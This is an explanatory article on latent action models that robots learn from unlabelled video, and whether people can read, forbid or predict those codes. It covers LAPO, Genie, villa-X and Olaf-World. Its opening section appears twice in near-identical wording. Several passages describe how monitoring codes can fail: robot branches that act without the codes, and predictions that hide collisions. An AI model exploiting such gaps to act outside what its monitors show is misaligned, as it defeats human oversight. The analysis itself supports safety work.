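# Oversight and constraint of agents that act through latent action codes learned from video

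## How an agent comes to act through learned codes

A latent action model is a pair of neural networks that learns, from unlabeled video, a set of codes for the changes between frames. Each code, or latent action, stands in for an action that nobody recorded. A robot learns most directly from demonstrations that pair every camera image with the command the robot executed at that moment, but these recordings are slow and expensive to make. Robotics researchers build latent action models so that they can also use the huge amount of existing video of people and machines handling objects. An agent (here, any system that chooses its next action from what its camera records) first learns to choose among the codes, and a small set of recordings with real commands later ties the codes to a particular machine.

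The agent turns camera images into learned codes, then turns those codes into motor commands. No person defined the codes, so anyone supervising the agent needs to know whether people can interpret them, whether blocking a code stops an unsafe action, and what the motors do in response to each code.

The idea goes back to ILPO (2019), which inferred hidden actions from recordings of a demonstrator whose real actions were missing, so that a learner could imitate the demonstrator. Playable Video Generation (2021) let a user steer a generated clip with a small set of codes. The steps described below are those of LAPO, a method for video games that Schmidt and Jiang introduced in *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023). *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (Bu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of learning the codes on simulated robot tasks, and LAPO ranked first on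 average.

### One transition, with the command missing

In an earlier frame, o, from a video of a robot arm, the gripper is above a table. In a later frame, o′, it is a few centimetres further left. No log remains of the commands the motors received.

The inverse dynamics model takes both frames and outputs a code. The forward dynamics model takes the earlier frame and the code, and predicts the later frame:

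z = IDM(o, o′)

ô′ = FDM(o, z)

loss = ‖ô′ − o′‖²

The loss is the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one, and gradient descent adjusts both networks together to reduce it. The real frame comes from the video, so nobody has to label anything.

So far, though, nothing makes z mean "left". The easiest way to predict perfectly is for the inverse model to pack all of o′ into z and for the forward model to unpack it, which would make the code a picture. Schmidt and Jiang prevent this by making z an information bottleneck, a channel too narrow for a picture. The forward model already has o, so z only needs to carry the difference between the frames, not the table or the colour of the arm. They hypothesize that in a deterministic world, one very short description of that difference is the action the agent took. This depends on the agent being the main cause of change. A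 person walking behind the arm also alters the frame, and such exogenous change (change the agent did not cause) competes with the action for the channel's limited capacity.

Vector quantisation is the usual way to limit how much information the inverse model passes to the forward model. The model keeps a codebook, a fixed-length list of vectors c₁ to cₘ that are adjusted during training. It replaces the inverse model's output with the nearest vector in the codebook and passes only that vector to the forward model. With eight entries, a single token carries at most three bits, while an uncompressed colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels holds almost a hundred thousand. Picking the nearest entry gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the training procedure passes the gradient back through this step unchanged, as if the replacement had not happened.

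Quantisation also helps codes keep the same meaning across scenes. Both networks receive the earlier frame, so a code could mean "left" in one scene and "up" in another, and the predictions would still be correct. A short list of codes that has to serve every scene pushes the inverse model to reuse them consistently, though it doesn't guarantee consistency. The list is not always short, because robot models often use several tokens for each transition. Four tokens from a codebook of eight give 4,096 combinations.

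A narrow channel can lose important information. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *villa-X* that a closing gripper or a rotating wrist changes few pixels, so a model that learns from pixels tends to neglect these motions, even though a grasp depends on them. This is a problem for a supervisor, because the codes may describe the moment of contact badly even when they describe the sweep of the arm well.

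Some systems use continuous codes, which are vectors that can take any value within limits set by a penalty, instead of a finite codebook. Bu and colleagues compared the two and found almost no difference on the LIBERO benchmark, while the codebook did slightly worse on the two-armed tasks of RoboTwin2.0. On LIBERO-Plus, with altered starting positions for the robot, the codebook averaged 51.7% success, against 43.3% to 46.8% for the continuous versions. This gives some reason to prefer a codebook for performance, at least when conditions shift. A codebook is also preferable for oversight because a person can go through a finite list entry by entry.

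### From codes to commands

A robot cannot use the inverse model while it is acting, because the model needs a later frame that does not exist yet. The second stage of the pipeline therefore trains a latent policy, π, which chooses a code from the present frame alone. The frozen inverse model labels each frame o in the video collection with a code z for what came next, and the policy learns to reproduce those labels. In LAPO, the loss is ‖π(o) − z‖². In robot systems, the policy is usually a vision-language model that also receives an instruction such as "close the drawer". The policy learns to choose the codes for whatever the people or machines in the video tended to do in a given situation.

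The third stage connects codes to real control space, the commands that the machine executes. The inverse model assigns a code to each transition in a small dataset with recorded commands, and another network, the action decoder d, learns to map each code to the recorded command. At run time the agent computes a = d(π(o)). Where the agent can practise and collect rewards, Schmidt and Jiang also fine-tune the policy and decoder together by reinforcement learning. This probably makes oversight harder, though they did not set out to measure that effect, because the reward does not require a code to keep the meaning it had in the video.

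Designs differ in what the decoder receives besides the code. *ELA* (2026) maps the code alone to several commands in sequence, so the code determines what the arm does. *From Pixels to Tokens* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives its action head image features and the state of the robot's joints. The extra inputs are useful because moving "left" requires different joint motions depending on where the arm is. But the same code then produces different commands in different situations, so a person who knows only the code can't fully predict what the robot will do.

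### Where the code is when the robot moves

Whether there is any code to inspect depends on what the designers do with it after training.

In some systems, as in the pipeline above, the policy chooses a code and a decoder turns it into a command. *From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning from video, describes UniVLA, a 2025 robot model, as working this way. The system in *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) also works this way, and its action head takes only the latent actions as input.

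Other systems use the codes only in pretraining. LAPA trains a vision-language model to predict codes, then replaces its output layer with one that produces real commands. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a related method for NVIDIA's humanoid model, which uses latent actions as training targets for human video, as if they were commands for another kind of robot. The deployed model outputs motor actions.

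The other systems keep the code alongside the real command. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes GO-1, from the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT, which first predicts a few code tokens and then generates control signals conditioned on them. The robot in *DreamX* (2026) generates codes alongside low-level actions, and in *SALA* (2026) a single network predicts codes and conditions its actions on that prediction.

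Monitoring latent codes gives weaker oversight when a model produces them alongside the robot's commands than when it decodes the commands from them. In villa-X, Chen and colleagues hid the codes from the robot branch entirely for half of the time during training, and hid a random half of the tokens the rest of the time. They did this to keep the branch from relying too heavily on the codes, and found it crucial. The robot branch can therefore act without using the codes, so a code that looks safe on a monitor does not prove that the arm is carrying it out.

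A design that appears to choose a code and then decode it still needs checking, because the decoder may not receive the code. In the version that Lin and colleagues found most effective, the vision-language model learns to predict code tokens, but the action head works from the internal activations behind the prediction and never receives the tokens. Editing an output token would therefore not change the motion.

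It is unclear how much performance depends on the arrangement. Bu and colleagues averaged twelve configurations over three simulated benchmarks and got about 71% success when the policy decoded its codes, 70% when it dropped them, and 71% when it predicted codes and commands together. Chen and colleagues found far larger gaps. On one simulated arm, their side-by-side design averaged 40.8% and a LAPA-style variant averaged 1.0%. They built that variant on their own architecture, with a reduced training mix, so I would put more weight on Bu and colleagues' broader comparison.

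## How an agent comes to act through learned codes

A latent action model is a pair of neural networks that learns, from unlabeled video, a set of codes for the changes between frames. Each code, or latent action, stands in for an action that nobody recorded. Robots learn most directly from demonstrations that pair every camera image with the command the robot executed at that moment, but these are slow and expensive to record. Robotics researchers build latent action models to make use of the huge amount of existing video of people and machines handling objects. An agent (here, any system that chooses its next action from what its camera records) first learns to choose among the codes. Researchers then use a small set of recordings with real commands to map the codes to a particular robot's commands.

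The agent turns what its camera records into learned codes that no person defined, then turns those codes into motor commands. To supervise the agent, people need to know whether they can interpret the codes, whether removing a code stops an unsafe action, and what the motors do in response to each code.

The idea goes back to 2019, when the ILPO method inferred hidden actions from recordings that lacked the demonstrator's real actions, so that a learner could imitate the demonstrator. Playable Video Generation (2021) used a small set of codes to let a user steer a generated clip. The standard recipe comes from LAPO, a method for video games that Schmidt and Jiang introduced in *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023). *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (Bu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of learning the codes on simulated robot tasks, and LAPO still performed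 best on average.

### One transition, with the command missing

For example, a video of a robot arm might include a frame o and a later frame o′. In o, the gripper is above a table, and in o′ it is a few centimetres further left. No record remains of the commands sent to the motors.

The inverse dynamics model takes both frames and outputs a code. The forward dynamics model takes the earlier frame and the code, and predicts the later frame:

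z = IDM(o, o′)

ô′ = FDM(o, z)

loss = ‖ô′ − o′‖²

The loss is the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one, and gradient descent adjusts both networks together to reduce it. The real frame comes from the video itself, so nobody has to label anything.

So far, nothing makes z mean "left". The easiest way to predict perfectly is for the inverse model to copy all of o′ into z and for the forward model to read it back out. Schmidt and Jiang prevent this by making z an information bottleneck, a channel too narrow to carry a whole frame. The forward model already has o, so z doesn't need to describe the table or the colour of the arm, only the difference between the frames. In a deterministic world, one very short description of that difference is the action the agent took. They offer this as a hypothesis, and it depends on the agent being the main cause of change. A person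 walking behind the arm also alters the frame, and such exogenous change (change the agent did not cause) can take up some of z's limited capacity.

Vector quantisation is the usual way to limit how much information the inverse model can pass to the forward model. The model keeps a codebook, a fixed-length list of vectors c₁ to cₘ that training adjusts. It replaces each vector the inverse model outputs with the nearest codebook entry and passes only that entry to the forward model. With eight entries, each choice of entry carries at most three bits, compared with almost a hundred thousand in an uncompressed colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels. Choosing the nearest entry gives gradient descent no useful gradient, so training passes the gradient back as if the replacement had not happened.

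Quantisation also helps keep the meaning of each code consistent across scenes. Both networks receive the earlier frame, so a code could come to mean "left" in one scene and "up" in another, and the predictions would still be correct. Sharing a short list of codes across all scenes pushes the inverse model to reuse them consistently, though it doesn't guarantee this. The list is not always short, because robot models often use several tokens for each transition, and four tokens from a codebook of eight give 4,096 combinations.

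A narrow channel can lose important information. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *villa-X* that a closing gripper or a rotating wrist changes few pixels, so a model that learns from pixels tends to neglect these motions even though they are critical for control. The codes may therefore describe the sweep of the arm well but the moment of contact badly, which is a problem for a supervisor.

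Some systems use continuous codes instead of a codebook. These codes are vectors that can take any value within limits set by a penalty. Bu and colleagues compared the two kinds and found almost no difference on the LIBERO benchmark, while the codebook did slightly worse on the two-armed tasks of RoboTwin2.0. On LIBERO-Plus, with altered starting positions for the robot, the codebook reached 51.7% average success, against 43.3% to 46.8% for the continuous versions. This gives some reason to prefer a codebook for performance, at least when conditions shift. Oversight is another reason, because a person can go through a finite list of codes entry by entry.

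### From codes to commands

A robot cannot use the inverse model during a task, because the model needs a later frame that does not exist yet. The second stage of the pipeline therefore trains a latent policy, π, to choose a code from the present frame. The frozen inverse model labels each frame in the video collection with the code for what came next, and the policy learns to reproduce those labels. LAPO does this by minimizing ‖π(o) − z‖², where o is the present frame and z is its label. In robot systems the policy is usually a vision-language model, which also receives an instruction such as "close the drawer". The policy learns to choose codes for whatever the people or machines in the video tended to do in each situation.

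The third stage connects the codes to the commands that the machine executes. It needs a small dataset with recorded commands. The inverse model assigns a code to each transition in that dataset, and another network, the action decoder d, learns to map the code to the recorded command. At run time the agent computes a = d(π(o)). Where the agent can practise and collect rewards, Schmidt and Jiang also fine-tune the policy and decoder together by reinforcement learning. This probably makes oversight harder, because the reward does not depend on whether a code keeps the meaning it had in the video, though they did not set out to measure this effect.

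Decoders differ in what they receive besides the code. In *ELA* (2026), the decoder maps the code alone to a sequence of several commands, so the code determines what the arm does. *From Pixels to Tokens* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives its action head image features and the robot's state. The extra inputs help because "left" requires different joint motions depending on where the arm is. But the same code then produces different commands in different situations, so a person who knows only the code can only partly predict what the robot will do.

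### Where the code is when the robot moves

Whether there is any code to inspect depends on what the designers do with it after training.

In some systems the policy chooses a code and a decoder turns it into a command, as in the pipeline above. *From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning from video, describes UniVLA, a 2025 robot model, as working this way. The system in *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) also works this way, and its action head takes only latent actions as input.

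Other systems use the codes in pretraining and then drop them. The standard example is LAPA, a robot model that learned codes from video of robots and people. NVIDIA's humanoid model, described in *GR00T N1* (2025), takes a related approach. It was trained to predict latent actions for human video, treating them as the commands of another kind of robot, but the deployed model outputs motor actions.

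The rest keep producing codes alongside the real commands. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes how GO-1, from the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT, first predicts a few code tokens and then generates control signals conditioned on them. The robot in *DreamX* (2026) generates codes alongside low-level actions, and in *SALA* (2026) one network predicts codes and generates actions conditioned on that prediction.

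Monitoring latent action codes gives weaker oversight when a model generates them alongside the robot's commands than when it derives the commands from them. villa-X also generates the two together, and Chen and colleagues limited the robot branch's access to the codes during training. Half of the time the branch had no access to them, and otherwise a random half of the tokens was masked. They found this crucial for keeping the branch from relying too heavily on the codes. Because the branch can therefore act without the codes, a code that looks safe does not prove that the arm is carrying it out.

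An agent that appears to choose a code and then decode it into motion may not work that way, so its design needs checking. In one design that Lin and colleagues tested, the vision-language model learns to predict code tokens, but the action head uses the internal activations behind the prediction and never receives the token. Editing the token as it is output would therefore not change the motion.

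It is unclear how much the arrangement affects performance. Bu and colleagues averaged twelve configurations over three simulated benchmarks and got about 71% success when the policy decoded its codes, 70% when it dropped them, and 71% when it predicted codes and commands together. Chen and colleagues found much larger gaps. On one simulated arm, their side-by-side design averaged 40.8% and a LAPA-style variant averaged 1.0%. But they built that variant themselves, on their own architecture and with a reduced training mix, so Bu and colleagues' broader comparison deserves more weight. If that comparison is right, a developer can keep the codes for oversight with little or no loss of performance.

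Companies selling robot models have mostly chosen approaches other than action codes learned from video. GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April with a commercial licence, was trained on 20,854 hours of first-person human video with hand tracking, and it outputs continuous action vectors. Its announcement mentions "high-level action tokens" passing between the two halves of the model, but NVIDIA does not present them as codes learned from video. AGIBOT launched GO-2, the successor to GO-1, in the same month, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot unveils GO-2 model to bridge AI reasoning and robotic action* (2026). GO-2 plans in a sequence of coarse actions. *ACoT-VLA* (2026) introduced this kind of planning, using rough reference trajectories and latent cues drawn from the model's internal representations. AGIBOT's reason for the change is directly relevant to supervision. According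 to its *The Unity of Reasoning and Action*, control modules in earlier designs "often bypass reasoning signals", and a robot with a reasonable plan did not always follow it.

| System | What the policy produces at run time | Learned code to inspect? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | a code, then a decoded command | yes | Zheng and colleagues |
| ELA | a code, then a decoded command | yes | *ELA* |
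| GO-1 | code tokens, then a command conditioned on them | yes, but the command may depart from it | OpenDriveLab |
| villa-X | codes and commands together | yes, but the command may depart from it | Chen and colleagues |
| LAPA | a command | no | Zheng and colleagues |
| GR00T N1 | a command | no | *GR00T N1* |
| GR00T N1.7 | a command | no | NVIDIA |
| GO-2 | a coarse action plan, then a command | no, though the plan may be readable | AGIBOT |

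For the newest commercial models here, supervision has to work on coarse plans or on the commands themselves. This evidence covers only two companies, and GO-1 remains available on AGIBOT's development platform. Research is less settled. ELA, SALA and DreamX, all from November 2026, still use a code while the robot moves.

### Codes from video and codes from commands

Engineers also use "latent action" for codes that compress known robot commands, and these raise different questions from codes learned from video. Lin and colleagues distinguish the two kinds by what goes into the encoder. An image-based latent action comes from a pair of frames, and its decoder has to predict the later frame. An action-based one comes from a sequence of robot commands, and its decoder has to reconstruct those commands. *From Imagined Futures to Executable Actions* (2026) lists VQ-BeT and QueST, two methods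 for generating robot behaviour, among those that build discrete codes for actions.

The two kinds of code give a supervisor different information. An engineer can print the commands that a compressed action token represents and measure the reconstruction error, but the token doesn't include a picture of the result. A code learned from video comes with a predicted picture, but it has no command until someone fits the action decoder, usually on little data. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, image-based codes helped more with long tasks and unfamiliar scenes, while action-based codes helped more with complicated coordination, so engineers have reason to keep using both. Some models combine the two. The latent action model in villa-X has an extra network that predicts the robot's future joint states and commands from the code, which ties the code to a robot's body wherever robot data exist.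 For human video without such data, the developers leave this prediction term out of the loss.

### What oversight asks of a code

Zheng and colleagues judge latent actions hard to verify, debug or constrain to physically valid behaviour. They were writing about reliable control, not safety. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that research in this field concentrated on capability, and it asked for more work on safety and human alignment. Zheng and colleagues' criticism can still be turned into three requirements.

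A person has to be able to say what a code does, for example that codebook entry 5 moves the gripper left, and that description has to hold in other scenes too. A few clips in which entry 5 goes with leftward motion are a start. But quantisation discourages, and does not prevent, one entry having different meanings in different scenes, and clips from a single scene would not reveal this fault.

For the constraint to work, forbidding a code must also stop the behaviour. If a policy acts through a codebook and entry 5 moves the gripper left, setting that entry's probability to zero makes the policy take its next choice. The gripper may still move left, though, through another entry or two in a row. A continuous code has no separate entries to remove, so someone must decide how large a region of values around it to forbid. Where the robot branch can act without the codes, the ban may not affect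 the motors at all.

The last requirement is that someone knows the code's real effect on this machine in its present state. The forward model predicts only the next image, and its prediction may be based on video of other bodies. Zheng and colleagues note that a latent action can capture the coarse visual change but omit timing, force or the state of the gripper. A gentle push and a hard one can look the same in a pair of frames. So a supervisor might identify entry 5 correctly, deliberately allow it, and still misjudge how hard the arm will press on whatever is to its left.

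## Genie: do eight unlabelled codes keep their meaning?

Genie is a Google DeepMind video model that lets a person play inside a generated scene. The player supplies one picture, then picks a number from 0 to 7 for each new frame. Each number selects one of eight codes that the model learned from video, and nobody assigned them meanings. Genie is therefore a good test of whether people can describe what a code does and whether that description holds in another scene.

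For *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) collected about 244,000 hours of public footage of two-dimensional platform games. They rated 10,000 clips by hand for quality, trained a classifier on the ratings, and kept the best 30,000 hours. The footage did not record which buttons the players pressed. Genie learned its codes from this footage with an inverse and a forward model, much as LAPO does. After training, the researchers discarded both models and kept only the codebook. The player now chooses the code that the inverse model would have inferred, and a separate network of about ten billion parameters draws the frames.

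Genie limits its codebook to eight codes so that people can play it and each code has a visible effect. It reports that more codes brought some benefit but made the model harder to play for both humans and AI agents. It doesn't report the size of that benefit, so we don't know how much was lost by keeping the codes readable.

Genie's eight codes come without labels, so a new player has to learn what each one does. Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on a new controller, and found that the meaning of each code "remained consistent" across different inputs. Their evidence is a grid of images showing four of the codes, each entered five times from four different starting frames. Each code gave matching results across the frames, and they label these codes left, right, jump and no-op (do nothing). They don't label the other four. Genie also produced clear character movement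 from sketches and photographs unlike anything in its training footage.

The controller comparison is probably fair for the common moves. But the researchers chose the examples, and they don't report how often a code had the effect its label describes. They also decided not to release the trained model or its data, so outsiders couldn't measure this themselves.

The Genie paper also describes a second model, with 2.5 billion parameters, trained on robot videos without the recorded commands. Three of its codes looked like down, up and left movements from three different starting frames. None of the codes named in the paper closes the gripper. One of the others may, but the omission fits Chen and colleagues' concern that a closing gripper changes too few pixels for a code to capture well.

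### The controllability score

Bruce and colleagues also measured how much the codes affect the picture:

ΔₜPSNR = PSNR(xₜ, x̂ₜ) − PSNR(xₜ, x̂ₜ′)

Here xₜ is the real frame at step t. The model generates x̂ₜ using the codes that the inverse model inferred from the real video, and x̂ₜ′ using codes picked at random. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures in decibels how close a frame is to the original. If the model ignored the codes, the two generated frames would be equally close to the real one and the score would be about zero.

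Four frames in, the score was 1.91 decibels on platform games and 2.07 on robot video. A gap of 1.91 decibels means that random codes leave roughly 55% more squared error than the inferred ones. A variant whose inverse model took compressed tokens as input instead of raw pixels scored lower, at 1.33 and 1.65, even though its game videos were slightly better by the researchers' measure of video quality. Good video quality therefore doesn't guarantee that the codes control much.

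The score can't detect a code that means "left" in one game and "up" in another, because the codes inferred from each video would still do better on it than random codes. It also pools all the codes, so a rarely used code with erratic effects would hardly lower it.

### Two hundred samples in CoinRun

The CoinRun test bears more directly on whether the codes keep their meaning. CoinRun is a platform game with automatically generated levels, and it is part of Procgen, the set of games in which Schmidt and Jiang found clusters among LAPO's codes. It was almost certainly not in Genie's training data. Bruce and colleagues used Genie's frozen inverse model to assign codes to videos of an expert player (itself a trained agent), then trained a latent policy on them.

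Genie turns codes into commands with a dictionary, whereas LAPO trains a decoder. To build the dictionary, the researchers took a small set of transitions with the true button recorded and listed each button under the code the inverse model assigned to its transition. At run time, the policy picks a code and the agent draws a button from that code's list, without using the screen to choose among the buttons.

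With as few as 200 labelled samples, this agent solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's real button presses. This is good evidence that the codes keep their meaning, because a code that meant "left" in one part of a level and "jump" in another would have had both buttons in its list, and the agent would have kept pressing the wrong one.

The test covers only one game, though, and it is of the same kind as the training footage. If the 200 samples were spread evenly, each of the eight codes would get 25, but a code that appears in 1% of transitions would get about two, and one that the expert never used would get none. An agent can finish levels even if such a code is mislabelled, and Bruce and colleagues did not break the result down by code. This gap matters to a supervisor because the unusual actions may well be the ones to worry about.

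"Genie: Generative Interactive Environments" does not compare codebooks from two training runs. The loss doesn't determine which number gets which meaning, so a retrained model could put "jump" under 2 instead of 6, or split it between two codes. Anyone who keeps a list of labelled or forbidden codes should expect to redo it after every retraining.

### Sending a code to another video and back

Platform games look much alike on screen. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) tested latent action codes on ordinary web video, where the camera moves and almost anything may happen. They compared codes from a codebook against two kinds of continuous code, one limited by added noise and the other, called sparse codes, limited by a penalty that pushes most of the numbers in each code towards zero.

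Their test is a round trip between two unrelated videos. They infer codes from video A and apply them to video B, so that the forward model predicts B as if A's action had happened there. They then infer codes from that prediction, apply them to A, and measure how much worse the prediction of A becomes. They measure error with LPIPS, a visual difference score where lower is better. Kinetics contains videos of human activity, and RECON contains navigation recordings.

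| Kind of code | Capacity | Kinetics, original codes | Kinetics, after the round trip | Increase on Kinetics | Increase on RECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | low | 0.26 | 0.31 | ×1.20 | ×1.21 |
| Sparse | high | 0.19 | 0.24 | ×1.30 | ×1.14 |
| Noisy | low | 0.30 | 0.34 | ×1.13 | ×1.15 |
| Noisy | high | 0.20 | 0.26 | ×1.34 | ×1.22 |
| Codebook | low | 0.32 | 0.33 | ×1.03 | ×1.03 |
| Codebook | high | 0.27 | 0.29 | ×1.07 | ×1.05 |

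The codebook lost the least accuracy in the round trip, but it was also the least accurate to begin with, which weakens its apparent advantage for oversight. The codebook models predicted ordinary video little better than a model with no code, and when a man walked into a scene they drew something like a blob. Even after the round trip, the high-capacity continuous codes had lower error than the best codebook.

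A code could also transfer to another video by storing the whole next frame. To test for this, Garrido and colleagues joined the beginning of one video to the end of another, so that only a code that stored the next frame could predict what came after the cut. The prediction error at least doubled for every kind of code, so none was simply storing the next frame.

However, the round trip can miss a change in a code's meaning between videos. Suppose a code means "left" in video A and "up" in video B. Applied to B, it moves something up. The inverse model infers the same code from that upward motion, and the code moves things left again in A. The trip adds no error, even though the code meant two different things. A small increase in error therefore shows that codes can be applied and recovered, but it doesn't show that they mean the same thing in both videos.

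The generated videos are better evidence on that point. The researchers took the codes from a man moving left and applied them to a ball in flight, and the ball stopped and moved left too. They also applied a walking motion to a video of two people, and only the person nearest to the walker's position in the original picture began to move. They conclude that the codes describe motion at a place in the picture, relative to the camera.

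Genie may succeed partly because the character's left and the camera's left are always the same in a side-on platform game, so a dictionary of codes can work without information from the screen. Garrido and colleagues found that this fails elsewhere. When they trained a small network to turn known robot actions into codes without past frames as input, it learned to output a code that produced no movement, because the right code depended on where the camera was. If a supervisor labels a code "moves the arm left" and someone then moves the camera to the other side of the table, the label is probably wrong.

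### Swapping codes between human videos

A direct swap avoids the blind spot of the round trip, because someone looks at what the code does in the second scene. In *LAPT-Scale*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) learned continuous codes of 32 numbers from 23,300 hours of first-person human video. They replaced a target clip's code with one inferred from a donor clip and had the model predict the next moments. In all three pairs they present, the hands and objects in the target scene moved more like those in the donor clip, while the scene itself stayed largely the same.

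Three pairs judged by eye are weak evidence. The researchers don't report how many swaps failed, and the predictions cover only a short time. They also sorted 50,000 short stretches of video into 50 groups by code and found similar hand movements within a group despite different rooms and objects, but they show only a selection of the groups. *CLAW* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which neighbouring codes correspond to similar transitions across visually unrelated scenes. It also gives a reason to judge codes by eye, because recorded commands are an imperfect standard for a code's meaning. Different commands can produce nearly the same visible change, and much can change on screen when the command is to do nothing.

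Xiang and colleagues argue that codebooks are too coarse for hand movements. A simple classifier recognised the human action 71.3% of the time from their continuous codes and 23.2% of the time from a codebook model's codes. I would be cautious about the size of that gap, because the codebook model's picture-prediction figures are identical to those they list elsewhere for the older LAPA model. The comparison may therefore be with one weak codebook and not with codebooks in general. If the gap is even partly real, it is a problem for oversight, because the codes a person can inspect one by one would be the ones that miss the detail.

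The codes were useful for training. A robot policy succeeded in 55.0% of real trials with no human video, 63.3% after pretraining on codes from 1,000 hours of it, and 85.0% with 5,000 hours (60 trials each). But the finished policy outputs robot commands and uses the codes only in pretraining, so nobody can repeat the swap on the physical robot.

### Why the training loss allows codes to disagree

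Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Olaf-World*, give a short proof that the usual training loss does not make codes agree across scenes. Let E be the inverse model and D the forward model, and let c stand for a context, such as a scene or a viewpoint. For each context choose any reversible relabelling G_c of the codes, and define

E′(x, x′) = G_c(E(x, x′))

D′(x, z) = D(x, G_c⁻¹(z))

The new inverse model scrambles the code in a way that depends on the scene, and the new forward model unscrambles it before use. The two operations cancel:

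D′(x, E′(x, x′)) = D(x, G_c⁻¹(G_c(E(x, x′)))) = D(x, E(x, x′))

The predictions are unchanged, so the loss is too, and training does not favor the consistent pair over the scrambled one. But a code carried from scene A to scene B now has the effect of G_B⁻¹G_A applied to the original code, which can be a different action. The same argument holds for a codebook if G_c shuffles its entries. The penalty commonly used to limit continuous codes reduces this freedom but does not remove it. Jiang and colleagues work out that the codes' coordinates could still swap places or change sign between scenes, and a changed sign might turn "left" into "right".

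The proof shows that the loss permits codes to change meaning between scenes, but not that this happens in real networks. A network would have to recognise each scene and keep a separate scheme for it, which seems an odd thing to learn when one scheme would do. The CoinRun result is some evidence that Genie kept to one scheme, at least for common moves. The remaining question is how much the codes' meanings drift in practice.

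Jiang and colleagues tested whether latent action codes keep their meaning across viewpoints by training a probe, a small classifier, on the frozen codes. They used game-engine recordings with eight known controls (four directions of movement and four of the camera), trained the probe on first-person views, and tested it on third-person views without retraining. The score is macro-F1, which counts each control equally and has a maximum of 1. With codes from AdaWorld, an earlier model, the probe scored 0.60 on first-person views and 0.48 on third-person ones. A probe trained on third-person views scored 0.48 on those views and 0.50 on first-person ones, so switching viewpoint did not lower the score, but the score was already low.

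Their own method adds a reference that all scenes share. A frozen video encoder turns each frame into features, and the average change in those features over a clip gives a direction, τ. The model also averages the clip's codes into z̄, and a small network h maps that average into the same feature space. The extra loss is

1 − cos(h(z̄), τ)

This pushes clips with similar visible effects towards similar codes. For a probe trained on first-person views, the scores rose to 0.81 on first-person views and 0.63 on third-person ones. For a probe trained on third-person views, they rose to 0.83 on third-person views and 0.59 on first-person ones. The method helps, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar views is wider than it was for AdaWorld. A person who learned the codes from one viewpoint would still misread many of them from another. Turning the camera left or right caused much of the remaining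 confusion, because the same control moves the picture differently when the camera follows a character from behind.

*OpenNWM* (2026), a navigation model, gives similar evidence. Its codes kept their meaning across datasets better when it learned them from pixels and some recorded motion than from pixels alone. Adding recorded motion could therefore help make codes more stable, though it gives up part of the appeal of unlabelled video.

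When a transferred action would have caused a collision with an obstacle in the new scene, Olaf-World sometimes altered or removed the obstacle so the motion continued. A supervisor who checked a code by watching its predicted result would therefore not see the collision.

### What a probe can read and what a person can

In November 2026, Jiang and several of the same colleagues presented O2LaF in *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). O2LaF builds both the inverse and the forward model from one pretrained video generator. They again used probes, this time with very few labels. On the game-engine recordings, the probe had to get four controls right at once. With one labelled video, it did so 72.8% of the time on first-person views and 52.1% on third-person views. With 50 labelled videos, the rates rose to 88.0% and 94.4%.

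Robot arms were much harder. The researchers trained the codes only on human hands, then used a probe to recover a GR-1 humanoid robot's wrist movements from the codes. The probe's R², the share of the variation it explained, was 0.277. This was nearly double the 0.149 for the codes of DreamDojo, an earlier model, but left more than two thirds of the variation unexplained.

They also ran Garrido and colleagues' round trip between human and robot videos. O2LaF reconstructed the original better than DreamDojo did in both directions, but the test can miss a code that means one thing for a hand and another for a gripper, because such a code can still come back unchanged. Some researchers use a different label-free check, testing whether the codes for successive steps add up, but *Algebraic Consistency Alone Does Not Certify Temporal Structure in Latent Action Models* (2026) reports that a low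 error on this check does not establish that the codes captured the order of events.

The codes from which a classifier best recovers the action may also contain unrelated information, which the action score alone doesn't measure. When the researchers replaced O2LaF's inverse model with one built on V-JEPA 2, a different pretrained video model, the probe did slightly better, at 88.6% and 96.1%. But a second probe could also recover the average colours of the source scene from those codes, with R² between 0.51 and 0.82 for the three colour channels, compared with −0.30 to 0.22 when the video generator was the base. When the researchers transferred the V-JEPA 2 codes to a new scene, the old scene's appearance transferred too.

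A probe also can't show a supervisor what one particular code will do, only what a classifier can extract from codes in general. Genie has only eight codes, so a person can watch clips of each. O2LaF's codes are vectors of 32 numbers, so a person can't go through them one by one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of these codes is still poorly understood, and that interpreting one still largely means looking at the reference video it came from.

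## LAPO: turning codes into game controls from a few hundred labelled examples

A code learned from video has no effect until an action decoder turns it into a command. LAPO is the best-known evidence that a decoder can learn to do this from a few hundred labelled examples. In its experiments, extra labels soon stopped helping, and the reason matters for predicting what a code will make a machine do.

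### Two ways to fit the decoder

Schmidt and Jiang trained LAPO separately on each of the 16 Procgen games. An expert agent trained for 50 million frames supplied about 8 million frames of video. The researchers knew which button the expert pressed at every step, but withheld this information while LAPO learned its codes and its latent policy.

LAPO's codes can carry far more information than Genie's. The model splits a vector of 128 numbers into eight pieces and rounds each piece to one of 64 codebook entries. This allows 64⁸, or about 280 trillion, codes, which is too many for a person to review a clip of each.

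The researchers fitted the decoder in two ways. In the online version, the agent played the game and learned from the buttons it pressed and from its score. Within 4 million frames of play, it matched the expert on average and beat the expert in 9 of the 16 games. A reinforcement learning agent that started from scratch reached 44% of the expert's performance in the same number of frames.

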